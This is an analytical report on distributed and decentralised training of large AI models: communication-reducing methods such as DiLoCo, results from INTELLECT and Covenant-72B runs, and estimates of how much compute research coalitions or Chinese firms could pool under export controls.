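Suppose a site can send only the nearest whole number to each value, and one value is 0.3 in every round. Without error feedback, the site sends 0 every time and the others never receive the change. With error feedback, it sends 0 in the first round and records the unsent 0.3. In the next round it adds this to the new 0.3 to get 0.6, sends 1 and records −0.4. Over many rounds the messages add up to nearly the right total, though some of the information arrives late.

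Epoch AI considers having sites send only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each. This cuts the data sent about sixteenfold compared with sending every value at 16 bits, not counting the data needed to mark which values were sent. In the worked example, each exchange would then take about 100 seconds, or 2% of the computing time. The example uses only this sixteenfold compression, not the hundredfold compression that is unproven in these sources for data parallelism at scale.

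A coalition can also exchange data while its sites train, so that they spend less time waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the original method in three ways. It divided the model into fragments of three layers and exchanged one fragment at a time, so that the link carried a steady flow of data instead of occasional bursts. Sites kept training while a fragment was in transit. They also sent the outer gradients at 4 bits per number, but added up what they received at full precision.

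With these changes, a link of 1 gigabit per second looks sufficient for the worked example. The researchers describe a model of 100 billion parameters with 108 layers, which makes 36 fragments. At 4 bits per parameter, each fragment is about 1.4 GB and takes 11 seconds to send, or 22 if the all-reduce doubles the time. If each fragment is due every 100 steps, one is due about every 28 seconds, so the link can keep up and a fragment arrives no more than three steps late. In the experiments, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, and the researchers advised a limit of five steps.

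Streaming DiLoCo was tested on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes, which would have taken 1,097 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes, which would have taken under nine hours, and the two models had the same loss. The 400-fold saving comes from exchanging data a hundredth as often and compressing it fourfold. However, the test compared one site with two, and it is less clear how well the method works with many.

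The three changes also seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training a model of 1.5 billion parameters with the overlap but without the fragments broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings, and after about 500 with another taken from the Streaming DiLoCo experiments. A coalition can't assume that techniques from different papers can be combined safely, and discovering an instability halfway through a large run would be expensive.

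### Slow, failing and mismatched sites

In both versions of DiLoCo described so far, a slow site makes the others wait at the next exchange, and a site that fails may stop the whole run. This would be a serious problem for a coalition whose members own different chips and have other uses for them.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which a Google team published in April 2026, removes the common pace. Each site trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, the synchroniser. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser collects it from the sites that are ready and leaves out the rest. It needs a minimum number of sites, which can be as low as one, but it uses any spare time to wait briefly for more. It then gives each site's contribution a weight:

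weight = tokens processed × tokens processed per step

A site that has done more work since the last update counts for more. When a site comes back after a failure, it copies the current state from another site and resumes training.

To test this, the Decoupled DiLoCo team simulated the failures of a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip broke down once a year on average, or one breakdown every 26 seconds across the system. With eight independent groups of chips, the system did useful work 88% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism did so 58% of the time, even in a version that drops failed groups and continues. The simulated failures did little harm to the trained model, which had 5 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on tests with images, against 69.7 and 59.4 for ordinary training under the same failures.

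The team also mixed two types of Google's own accelerators, so that the slowest sites ran 18% behind the fastest, and artificially added a further 10% variation. When all eight sites had to wait for each other, they worked 84% of the time and the model averaged 54.4 on text tests. When the synchroniser accepted whichever site was ready, the sites worked all the time but the average fell to 51.4. With the brief wait for more sites, the average was 55.3 and no chips sat idle.

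These are good results for a coalition, but the conditions were favourable. The accelerators all came from one company, which also wrote the software and ran the network, and they differed little in speed. A Chinese coalition might have to combine Nvidia's A100s with Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different software and run at different speeds. The 2023 method already allowed each site to use its own type of chip, as long as the chips within a site matched, so the mathematics doesn't rule out such a combination, but the experiments don't show how well it would work.

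Decoupled DiLoCo is not decentralised training, despite its name, because somebody has to run the synchroniser. The synchroniser needs only ordinary processors, not accelerators, so export controls on AI chips would not stop a coalition from running one.

### What remains costly

Reducing communication leaves other problems, some of which grow with the number of sites. One is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, because each trains on its own data. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the outer gradients from different sites were almost at right angles to each other, which means that the sites' changes to the model had little in common. If M updates of equal length are all at right angles, their average is 1/√M as long as each one. With sixteen sites the average is a quarter as long, so a setting that suited a few sites makes the shared model change too slowly.

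The team corrected this by averaging the updates' lengths and directions separately. With sixteen sites, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5. The correction doesn't remove the disagreement, and results with sixteen sites were still slightly worse than with eight or fewer. The team expects larger models and more training text to reduce the difference.

Extra sites also bring diminishing returns. In the 2023 experiments, each additional site brought its own compute and data. Going from one site to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, but going from eight to 64, with eight times as much compute, lowered it only to 14.96. Those were very small models trained for a fixed number of steps, so the numbers don't apply to frontier models, but the cause is general. With more sites, the model processes more text per step but takes the same number of steps, and extra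 text in each step eventually adds little.

Charles and colleagues looked for the best batch size for larger models, meaning the total number of tokens that all the sites process in one step. It grew roughly as the number of sites to the power 0.34. The best batch for eight sites is therefore about twice as large as for one, so each site processes a quarter as much text per step. To keep all their chips busy, the members may have to use a larger batch than is best for the model. DiLoCo handles this better than ordinary training, whose results got worse quickly as batches grew, which helps a group with many chips and little time.

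Memory sets a minimum size for each site. Training normally requires storing the parameters and two further numbers per parameter for the AdamW optimiser. At 4 bytes per number, a model of 100 billion parameters needs 1,200 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so a site needs at least fifteen just to store these numbers. DiLoCo adds a second copy of the parameters and the momentum record, which is two-thirds more. Streaming DiLoCo keeps this extra data in the computer's ordinary memory and fetches one fragment at a time, so the accelerators need only 2% more memory. Data centres easily have enough memory, but a volunteer with one gaming card doesn't, so some open networks split the model between participants.

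### How the losses change with size

A coalition that wants a frontier model needs to know whether these drawbacks grow or shrink as models get larger. Charles and colleagues studied this with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs to predict large ones. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four and eight copies of each and searching for the best settings each time. The copies exchanged data every 30 steps, and each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers then used the formulas to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

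The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary data-parallel training. A plus sign means that DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | Loss with ordinary training | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
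| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Up to 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty for using several copies shrank steadily as models grew. Two copies ended up slightly better than ordinary training. The researchers conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training with scale, and their formulas express this as follows, where N is the number of parameters:

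ordinary training: loss ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

DiLoCo with four copies: loss ≈ 19.762 × N^(−0.0992)

DiLoCo with eight copies: loss ≈ 21.051 × N^(−0.1018)

The DiLoCo formulas predict a higher loss than ordinary training for small models, but the loss falls faster as models grow. Taken literally, they predict that DiLoCo will do better than ordinary training above around 4 billion parameters with four copies, and above around 10 billion with eight.

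The larger runs give some reason for caution about the formulas. With four copies, the penalty was still 0.3% at 10 billion parameters, where the formulas predict a small advantage. For ordinary training at that size, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.02, but the actual loss was 2.09. That 3% error is reasonable for a scaling law, but it is about ten times the difference between the methods, so the formulas can't be used to tell which method would do better at the frontier. The larger runs also used predicted settings, and a proper search for the best settings might have improved the results for either method.

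Small differences in loss can represent a good deal of compute. With eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 1.1% higher than in ordinary training. By the formula for ordinary training, a model with 11% fewer parameters would have the same loss. It would also use proportionally less text, so training it would take about 20% less compute. Epoch AI instead compares eight copies with one, which did better than ordinary training, and estimates the penalty at a factor of 1.5, equivalent to losing a third of the compute. It extrapolates to a factor of six for 10,000 sites, but calls this extrapolation naive.

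Comparing a coalition's training with single-copy DiLoCo is the fairer test against a leading developer, because a company with one huge cluster can use that method too. A single copy saves no communication, but DiLoCo's outer momentum step makes training slightly better. If the penalty is a factor of 1.5, ten organisations with 5,000 H100s each would need about ten months to train a model of Grok 4's size, instead of just under seven. That is longer than training runs usually take. The penalty may well be smaller for a model of that size, but nobody has measured it at that size.

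Other results favour coalitions. The penalty for exchanging data less often shrank as models grew. The best size for the outer update depended on the number of copies and the time between exchanges, but hardly on model size, so a group short of compute can find it by experimenting on small models. The pattern also held, with up to four copies, when the researchers trained models on 16 times the usual amount of text, as developers now often do to get more from a small model.

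Most of this favourable evidence comes from Google researchers testing a method that Google developed. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites a contrary result from Acker and colleagues (2025), whose variant of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training, and later training did not close the gap. The Google team's own models did better. After identical further training, their 5-billion-parameter model scored lower than the conventional one on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8).

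The small scale of the experiments limits this evidence more than who produced it. The largest of these controlled comparisons, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Some open networks have trained larger models, but without conventionally trained equivalents for comparison.

### Why reinforcement learning and inference spread more easily

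Everything so far concerns pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers follow it with post-training, which increasingly consists of reinforcement learning. In a common version that Epoch AI describes, the model writes many attempts at each problem, a program scores each attempt against the others, and the optimiser makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

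Generating attempts is inference, which means running a model without changing it. Each attempt is independent of the others, so the sites generating them don't need to average anything. They need a recent copy of the parameters, and they send back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is around 40 kilobytes, so 10,000 attempts total 400 megabytes. A 1 gigabit per second link can carry that in about three seconds, compared with 27 minutes for the outer gradients in the worked example.

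New parameters still have to travel to the sites, which also takes 27 minutes for a model of 100 billion parameters. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids the wait by letting sites keep generating text with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while the new one arrives.

Writing attempts also takes up most of the computing. Computing gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model, but a chip that writes text spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so the writing takes more chip-hours. Developers can increase writing's share further by having the sites write more attempts and discarding groups in which every attempt scored the same, since the model learns nothing from them. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, the sites that wrote attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, so in such a run four-fifths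 of the compute can come from scattered sites with slow links.

Each site also has lower requirements. A site that only writes has to store the parameters (200 GB in the example) but not the optimiser's data, so it needs a sixth of the memory that training takes. Memory speed limits how fast it writes, so a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory is at less of a disadvantage than in pre-training. TPP measures only arithmetic, which makes it a poorer guide to a chip's value for this work.

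Kryś and colleagues also judge post-training particularly well suited to distributed and decentralised settings. But it has to start from a capable model, so a coalition that can't pre-train one must use someone else's open-weight model. The sites that update the parameters also still need fast links among themselves or a method like DiLoCo.

Serving a finished model to users is easier still. A site with enough memory for the whole model loads the parameters once, then answers requests without exchanging anything with the other sites.

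## How large have such training runs been, and how good were the models?

Companies have trained frontier models across several of their own data centres, and independent participants have trained much smaller models together over the internet. The largest internet run used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

Writers often count the two kinds of run together because both divide the work between sites. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, uses Meta's Llama 3 and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 as its two case studies. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, while INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 at a time, from 30 contributors. A coalition that wanted to reach the frontier would need sites closer in size to Meta's but with separate owners, as in INTELLECT-1, so evidence from either kind of run covers only part of the coalition's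 problem.

### One company, several sites

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across multiple data centres, though Kryś and colleagues note that neither company has said how far apart the data centres were. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model of 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 km apart. The Nvidia test is better evidence about distance, since a company can easily run short, fast cables between buildings on one campus.

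The most detailed public results come from Google's experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo, the method that lets sites train at their own pace. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post that accompanied the technical paper, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard says is roughly what data centres can get from existing internet connections.

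He adds that the training went more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The comparison is presumably with ordinary training over similar links, where the chips would have spent most of their time waiting. The figure doesn't mean that four regions were faster than one data centre. The post doesn't give the number of training tokens or separate benchmark scores for this model, so outsiders can't work out its training compute or judge its quality.

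Smaller models provide better evidence on quality. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the Google team trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight groups of chips. At each size, the model scored about the same as a matching one trained in the ordinary way. The team also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as many frontier models do. One with 2.8 billion active parameters averaged 67.9 on text tests and 55.1 on tests with images, compared with 68.4 and 54.9 for ordinary training.

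These comparisons are fair because only the training method differed. But the 9-billion-parameter run used 141 billion tokens and about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1.

Some of Google's most striking figures come from simulations. Douillard reports that under simulated failures, 88% of Decoupled DiLoCo's time was useful, compared with 27% for ordinary training. The figure for ordinary training was 58% in the team's other comparison; it is much lower here because ordinary training can't continue without its failed chips. The team had only on the order of a thousand real chips. The post's bandwidth figures for eight data centres (0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198) are also simulated.

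The team also tested training with chips that are available only some of the time. The run started with four groups of chips and added more at intervals, to imitate computers that are free at night. The total amount of computing stayed the same, so any benefit from the extra chips would be a shorter run. When the number of groups doubled during those intervals, training took 75% as long as with four groups throughout. With ordinary data parallelism it took 102% as long, because transferring the model and exchanging gradients used up the time saved. The benchmark scores hardly changed. A group of universities could use the team's method to add idle machines to a run, provided their hardware and software were compatible.

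### How far could one company take this?

Epoch AI has worked out how large a training run a very rich company could carry out with ordinary data parallelism. It imagines data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

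The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. Each training step takes 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that communication adds no more than 5% to the length of the run. Sending 72 trillion numbers at 16 bits each takes 0.19 seconds over a link of 6 million gigabits per second. The signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network.

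Such a link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and their servers more than $150 billion.

Nobody has built this network, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find enough power. More sites mean more permits, more things that can fail and more complicated software. The study also assumes that developers can already coordinate hundreds of thousands of chips within each site. Even so, it makes a convincing case that distance is a minor cost for a company that can afford the chips. Google's experiments suggest that such a company could also spend less on cables if its sites exchanged data less often.

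A coalition of large data-centre owners could also pay for good links, but it may lack the authority of a single owner. Google chose the chips, wrote the software, set the timetable and kept the results. Its experiments can't show whether ten organisations would agree on these things, or whether the training would work as well if they compromised.

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was the first model of its size that independent contributors trained together across continents. The table compares it with two later runs.

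| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | December 2024 | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| Type of training | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Pre-training |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | No comparable figure | 1.1 trillion |
| Participants | 30 approved contributors | A central cluster and an open network of volunteers | At least 70, open to anyone with the hardware |
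| Chips | Up to 112 H100s at once | Mixed types | At least eight B200s per participant, with up to 20 participants at once |
| Links | 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second | About 0.6 gigabits per second for sending out the model | 0.5 gigabits per second down, 0.11 up |
| Share of time computing | 83% worldwide, 96% within the United States | Close to all of it on the central cluster | 94.5% |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | No comparable figure | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

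*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day training run on three continents. Companies and individuals supplied servers with eight H100s each, and the run grew from four servers to 14. Each server trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then exchanged its changes to the model with the others at 8 bits per number.

When all the servers were in the United States, the exchange typically took under two minutes. With servers in Europe and Asia as well, it took nearly eight. The chips achieved 43% of their peak speed without any exchanges, 41% within the United States and 36% worldwide. Meta's chips achieved 38% to 43% with Llama 3, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, so even the worldwide run wasn't much less efficient. Meta's task was harder, though, because it had to coordinate 16,000 chips on a model forty times as large.

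The software could usually cope when a server left. Once, four of the twelve servers dropped out together, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. A coalition with a few large members would be more vulnerable to this problem, since it could lose a large part of its computing power when one member left.

INTELLECT-1 was not a very good model for its time. Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with Meta's first LLaMA models, from 2023, which were also trained on a trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5, while LLaMA-7B, which has fewer parameters, scored 35.1 and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3, below both LLaMA-7B (78.2) and LLaMA-13B (81.1). The researchers acknowledge that it lagged well behind the best models of the time, which were trained on about ten times as much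 text.

Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 more favourably, estimating that its overall capability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out at around the same time and took a similar amount of compute to train. But Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming, so it is an undemanding standard for general ability. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training over long distances, because the models also differed in their training text and settings.

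### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest model that independent participants are known to have pre-trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Training Covenant-72B took eight times as much compute as training INTELLECT-1. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1,050 times as much as Covenant-72B. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years before the Covenant-72B report, took about 42 times as much as Covenant-72B.

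Participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. They compressed these updates by sending only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than sending every value at 32 bits. Error feedback kept the unsent remainder for later rounds. The run gives some evidence that data-parallel training can work at a fairly large scale with updates compressed more than a hundredfold.

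The reported link speeds are hard to reconcile with an exchange of 70 seconds. Even after compression, each update is about 2 GB, which takes well over two minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take about ten minutes more at 500 megabits per second. If the speed limits applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips, the exchange would take roughly the reported time. Otherwise, the links must have been faster than stated, or participants must have spent well under 94.5% of the time computing.

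Unlike INTELLECT-1, the run accepted strangers, so it needed a way to detect careless or dishonest work. In each round, a program called a validator tested a sample of the updates by applying each one to the model and checking whether the model's predictions improved. If an update helped more with randomly chosen text than with the text the participant was supposed to have used, the validator gave it a negative score, because the participant might have copied somebody else's work. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from 17 of them.

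Covenant-72B was not strictly decentralised, because it relied on this validator to choose the updates. Participants also exchanged their files through Cloudflare, a commercial storage provider. Anyone could join, but few people own eight B200s (a later and faster Nvidia accelerator than the H100). There were fewer participants than expected, so the organisers had to extend the training schedule to reach their target number of tokens.

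The model did much better than earlier ones trained over the internet. Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on several models without worked examples, which is why INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in its own report. The compute figures come from the usual formula.

| Model | Where it trained | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
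| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Data centre | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 |

Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. Better training text may explain some of that saving, because developers have become better at choosing it since Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. A fairer comparison would be with a model that one company trained in 2026 with the same compute and text. Nobody has trained such a model, which would cost as much as Covenant-72B did. Lidin and colleagues say that in small experiments with identical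 text, their method did better than ordinary training on some of the same tests. They attribute Covenant-72B's lower scores on HellaSwag and a few other tests mainly to differences in text and settings.

The results were also mixed after the team tuned the model for conversation. It followed instructions better than K2's chat version (64.7 against 45.5) but did worse on school mathematics problems (63.9 against 79.0). Both differences could come from the choice of tuning examples as easily as from the pre-training.

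An internet run can also go badly. Consilience 40B, from Nous Research, scored 24.2 on MMLU, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions. INTELLECT-1 did better with about a fifth of the compute. A competing project measured Consilience's score, using the checkpoint from Nous's first run, so it may not reflect what Nous's method can achieve. But the contrast with Covenant-72B suggests that a coalition's results would depend heavily on its training method and text, as well as on how many chips it gathered.

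### INTELLECT-2 and the doubts about its quality

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested whether volunteers could contribute to reinforcement learning. The training run started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Prime Intellect's own cluster updated the model's parameters and sent new versions to the volunteers, whose computers ran them to generate solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating computers.

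Each new version was a 62 GB file and took an average of 14 minutes to reach everyone. Enough checked solutions for the next update were ready 22 to 29 minutes after that. The central cluster kept training in the meantime and was seldom idle. Trusted computers also repeated part of the volunteers' calculations to check that the volunteers had used the right model. These checks took far less time than writing the solutions.

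The system worked, but the model barely improved on QwQ-32B. By the team's measurements, INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and QwQ-32B scored 76.6. That is a difference of less than one problem out of 30. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 64.9 and 64.8. INTELLECT-2 did slightly better on programming (67.8 against 66.1) and slightly worse at following instructions (81.5 against 83.4).

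Other researchers later retested INTELLECT-2 and found that it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues, who cite this result, say it is unclear whether the cause was decentralised training or flaws that affect reinforcement learning more broadly.

Decentralisation seems the less likely explanation. The volunteers' computers only used the model to generate text, and a single trusted cluster made every change to the parameters. The text came from a version of the model up to two updates old, but developers also accept such delays when all their chips are in one place. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning left less room for improvement and seemed to make further training unstable. Scores on short mathematics tests also vary with the settings and random choices of each evaluation, so neither the small gain nor the later loss is well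 established.

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports a score of 88.0 on the 2025 AIME problems, 23 points more than INTELLECT-2. The gain can't be attributed to centralisation, because INTELLECT-3 started from a different and newer model. Epoch AI expects INTELLECT-3's success to lead to larger decentralised runs, since it used the same kind of reinforcement learning. Still, a company founded to promote decentralised training used a conventional cluster for a more ambitious model.

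### What no run has tested

None of these runs brought rival institutions together. INTELLECT-1's contributors were sponsors, and Covenant-72B's participants worked for rewards. In each case one organisation chose the model and the training text and published the result for anyone to use, so participants did not have to reveal valuable data to a competitor or argue over who would own the model. Covenant-72B's validator could test whether an update was useful, but it could not settle disputes of this kind.

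The runs are also weak evidence of what a coalition could do with the chips that export controls leave available. INTELLECT-1 used H100s and Covenant-72B used B200s, both far above the threshold at which exports to China need a licence. Nobody has published a comparable run on Huawei's Ascend chips, or on a mixture of Ascend and Nvidia chips. INTELLECT-2 accepted many types of hardware, but only for generating text, and Google mixed only its own accelerators.

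Size is the other large gap. A training run like Grok 4's needs at least 37,000 H100s for nine months. If each participant had eight, as in INTELLECT-1, a coalition would need more than 4,600 participants, and every update would combine the work of far more sites than anyone has tried. With 20 participants, as in Covenant-72B, each would need 1,850 chips. Having fewer, larger sites is more realistic because there would be far fewer copies of the model to synchronise, though these sites would need faster links.

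No one has published a test in which a few independent owners, with thousands of chips each, train a model together. The companies that have trained frontier models across several sites had that many chips, but they haven't published how much quality or time they lost by splitting the work.

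## How much computing power could a coalition assemble?

A coalition that pools computing power has only the chips its members already own or can still obtain, and it loses some of their capacity by spreading training over several sites. As Kryś and colleagues point out, low-communication methods affect how developers can use computing power but don't change the amount they need. Pooling therefore helps only if the members' combined chips are enough to train the model they want.

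For a coalition, the hardware formula for training compute needs one more factor:

usable compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time × distribution efficiency

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve inside each site. Distribution efficiency is the share of that work that remains useful after losses from waiting for exchanges between sites and from copies of the model drifting apart.

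The waiting can be short. Chips were idle 17% of the time in INTELLECT-1's worldwide run and, according to its developers, 5.5% of the time in Covenant-72B's. The drift may waste more compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 for eight copies and by six for 10,000. Both estimates fit a curve that grows as the number of sites to the power 0.195. For twenty sites, the curve gives a factor of 1.8, so about 56% of the compute would be useful, or roughly half after allowing for some waiting. This is probably pessimistic, because the penalty shrank as models grew in the small experiments behind it. A coalition of about twenty members could reasonably expect to lose between 10% and 50% of its compute.

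### Twenty research institutions

Suppose that twenty research institutions each lawfully own 1,000 H100s and devote all of them to one model for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, and before any distribution loss, the coalition performs

20,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A 10% loss leaves about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a 50% loss leaves about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Both are more than the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, but only 6% to 11% of the estimate for Grok 4.

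These numbers are illustrative, and no such coalition exists. The assumed 40% utilisation is close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3 and what INTELLECT-1 achieved within the United States. It may be a little cautious, because Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 560 trillion useful operations per second from each H100, compared with about 400 trillion assumed here. It is more generous to assume that every institution would give up all its chips for three months.

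With 20,000 H100s between them, the twenty institutions could reproduce the frontier of 2023 but not that of 2025. Together they could train a model of GPT-4's size in one to two months, whereas one of them alone would need about 19 months. A model of Grok 4's size would take all twenty more than two years, even assuming the smaller loss, and the frontier would have advanced by then.

### China

Chinese companies have far more chips than this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of supply and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, mostly from chips acquired by the end of 2025. It puts the world total at about 20 million.

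| Source | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these H100 equivalents are in China, some 9% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure, using customs records and estimates of Chinese production to put China's share of the AI compute delivered since 2022 at about 10%. But the figures that make up these totals are very uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000, nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Counts differ even for legal sales of A800s and H800s, with ChinaTalk at about 240,000 and CSIS at 790,000.

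A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI industry would need for the work it does, also came to about 2.8 million. Its author warns that errors could have made the two figures match by coincidence. If both estimates are right, most of the chips are already in use, so joint training would take computing power away from coalition members' own products and experiments.

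Not all of these chips suit training either. China's 1.5 million H20s amount to only about 224,000 H100 equivalents because each chip has so little arithmetic power, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving models to users. H100 equivalents measure theoretical peak speed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that real performance can differ. The measure probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's.

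A developer can run a whole training job inside a foreign data centre and send it only instructions and data. Long-distance delays are therefore a weak reason for ChinaTalk's other doubt, about whether Chinese developers could use the chips abroad for large training runs. Some sites in the region are large enough for this. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in Johor, Malaysia, held 280,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026. Whether a restricted company may rent such capacity is a legal question.

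China's domestic chip supply is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That would be more computing power than all the Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count, but less than 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which is 23 million H100 equivalents on the same measure.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is holding Huawei back. Half of the 2026 chips use slower memory as a result. Huawei designed these chips for the early stage of answering a user's request. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

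### Would Chinese companies need to pool?

A tenth of the chips inside China, about 180,000 H100 equivalents, could perform 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A loss of 10% to 50% would leave between half and all of the compute used to train Grok 4. China therefore has enough chips in total to reach the mid-2025 frontier, and the constraint is how many of them one organisation controls.

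The largest Chinese companies may already have enough computing power to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 without a partner. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Alibaba used all of it for one model at 40% utilisation, it could match Grok 4's training compute in less than four months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia that uses only Ascend chips and had computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s as of August 2026. It would need about six months at the same utilisation, which Ascend chips may not achieve.

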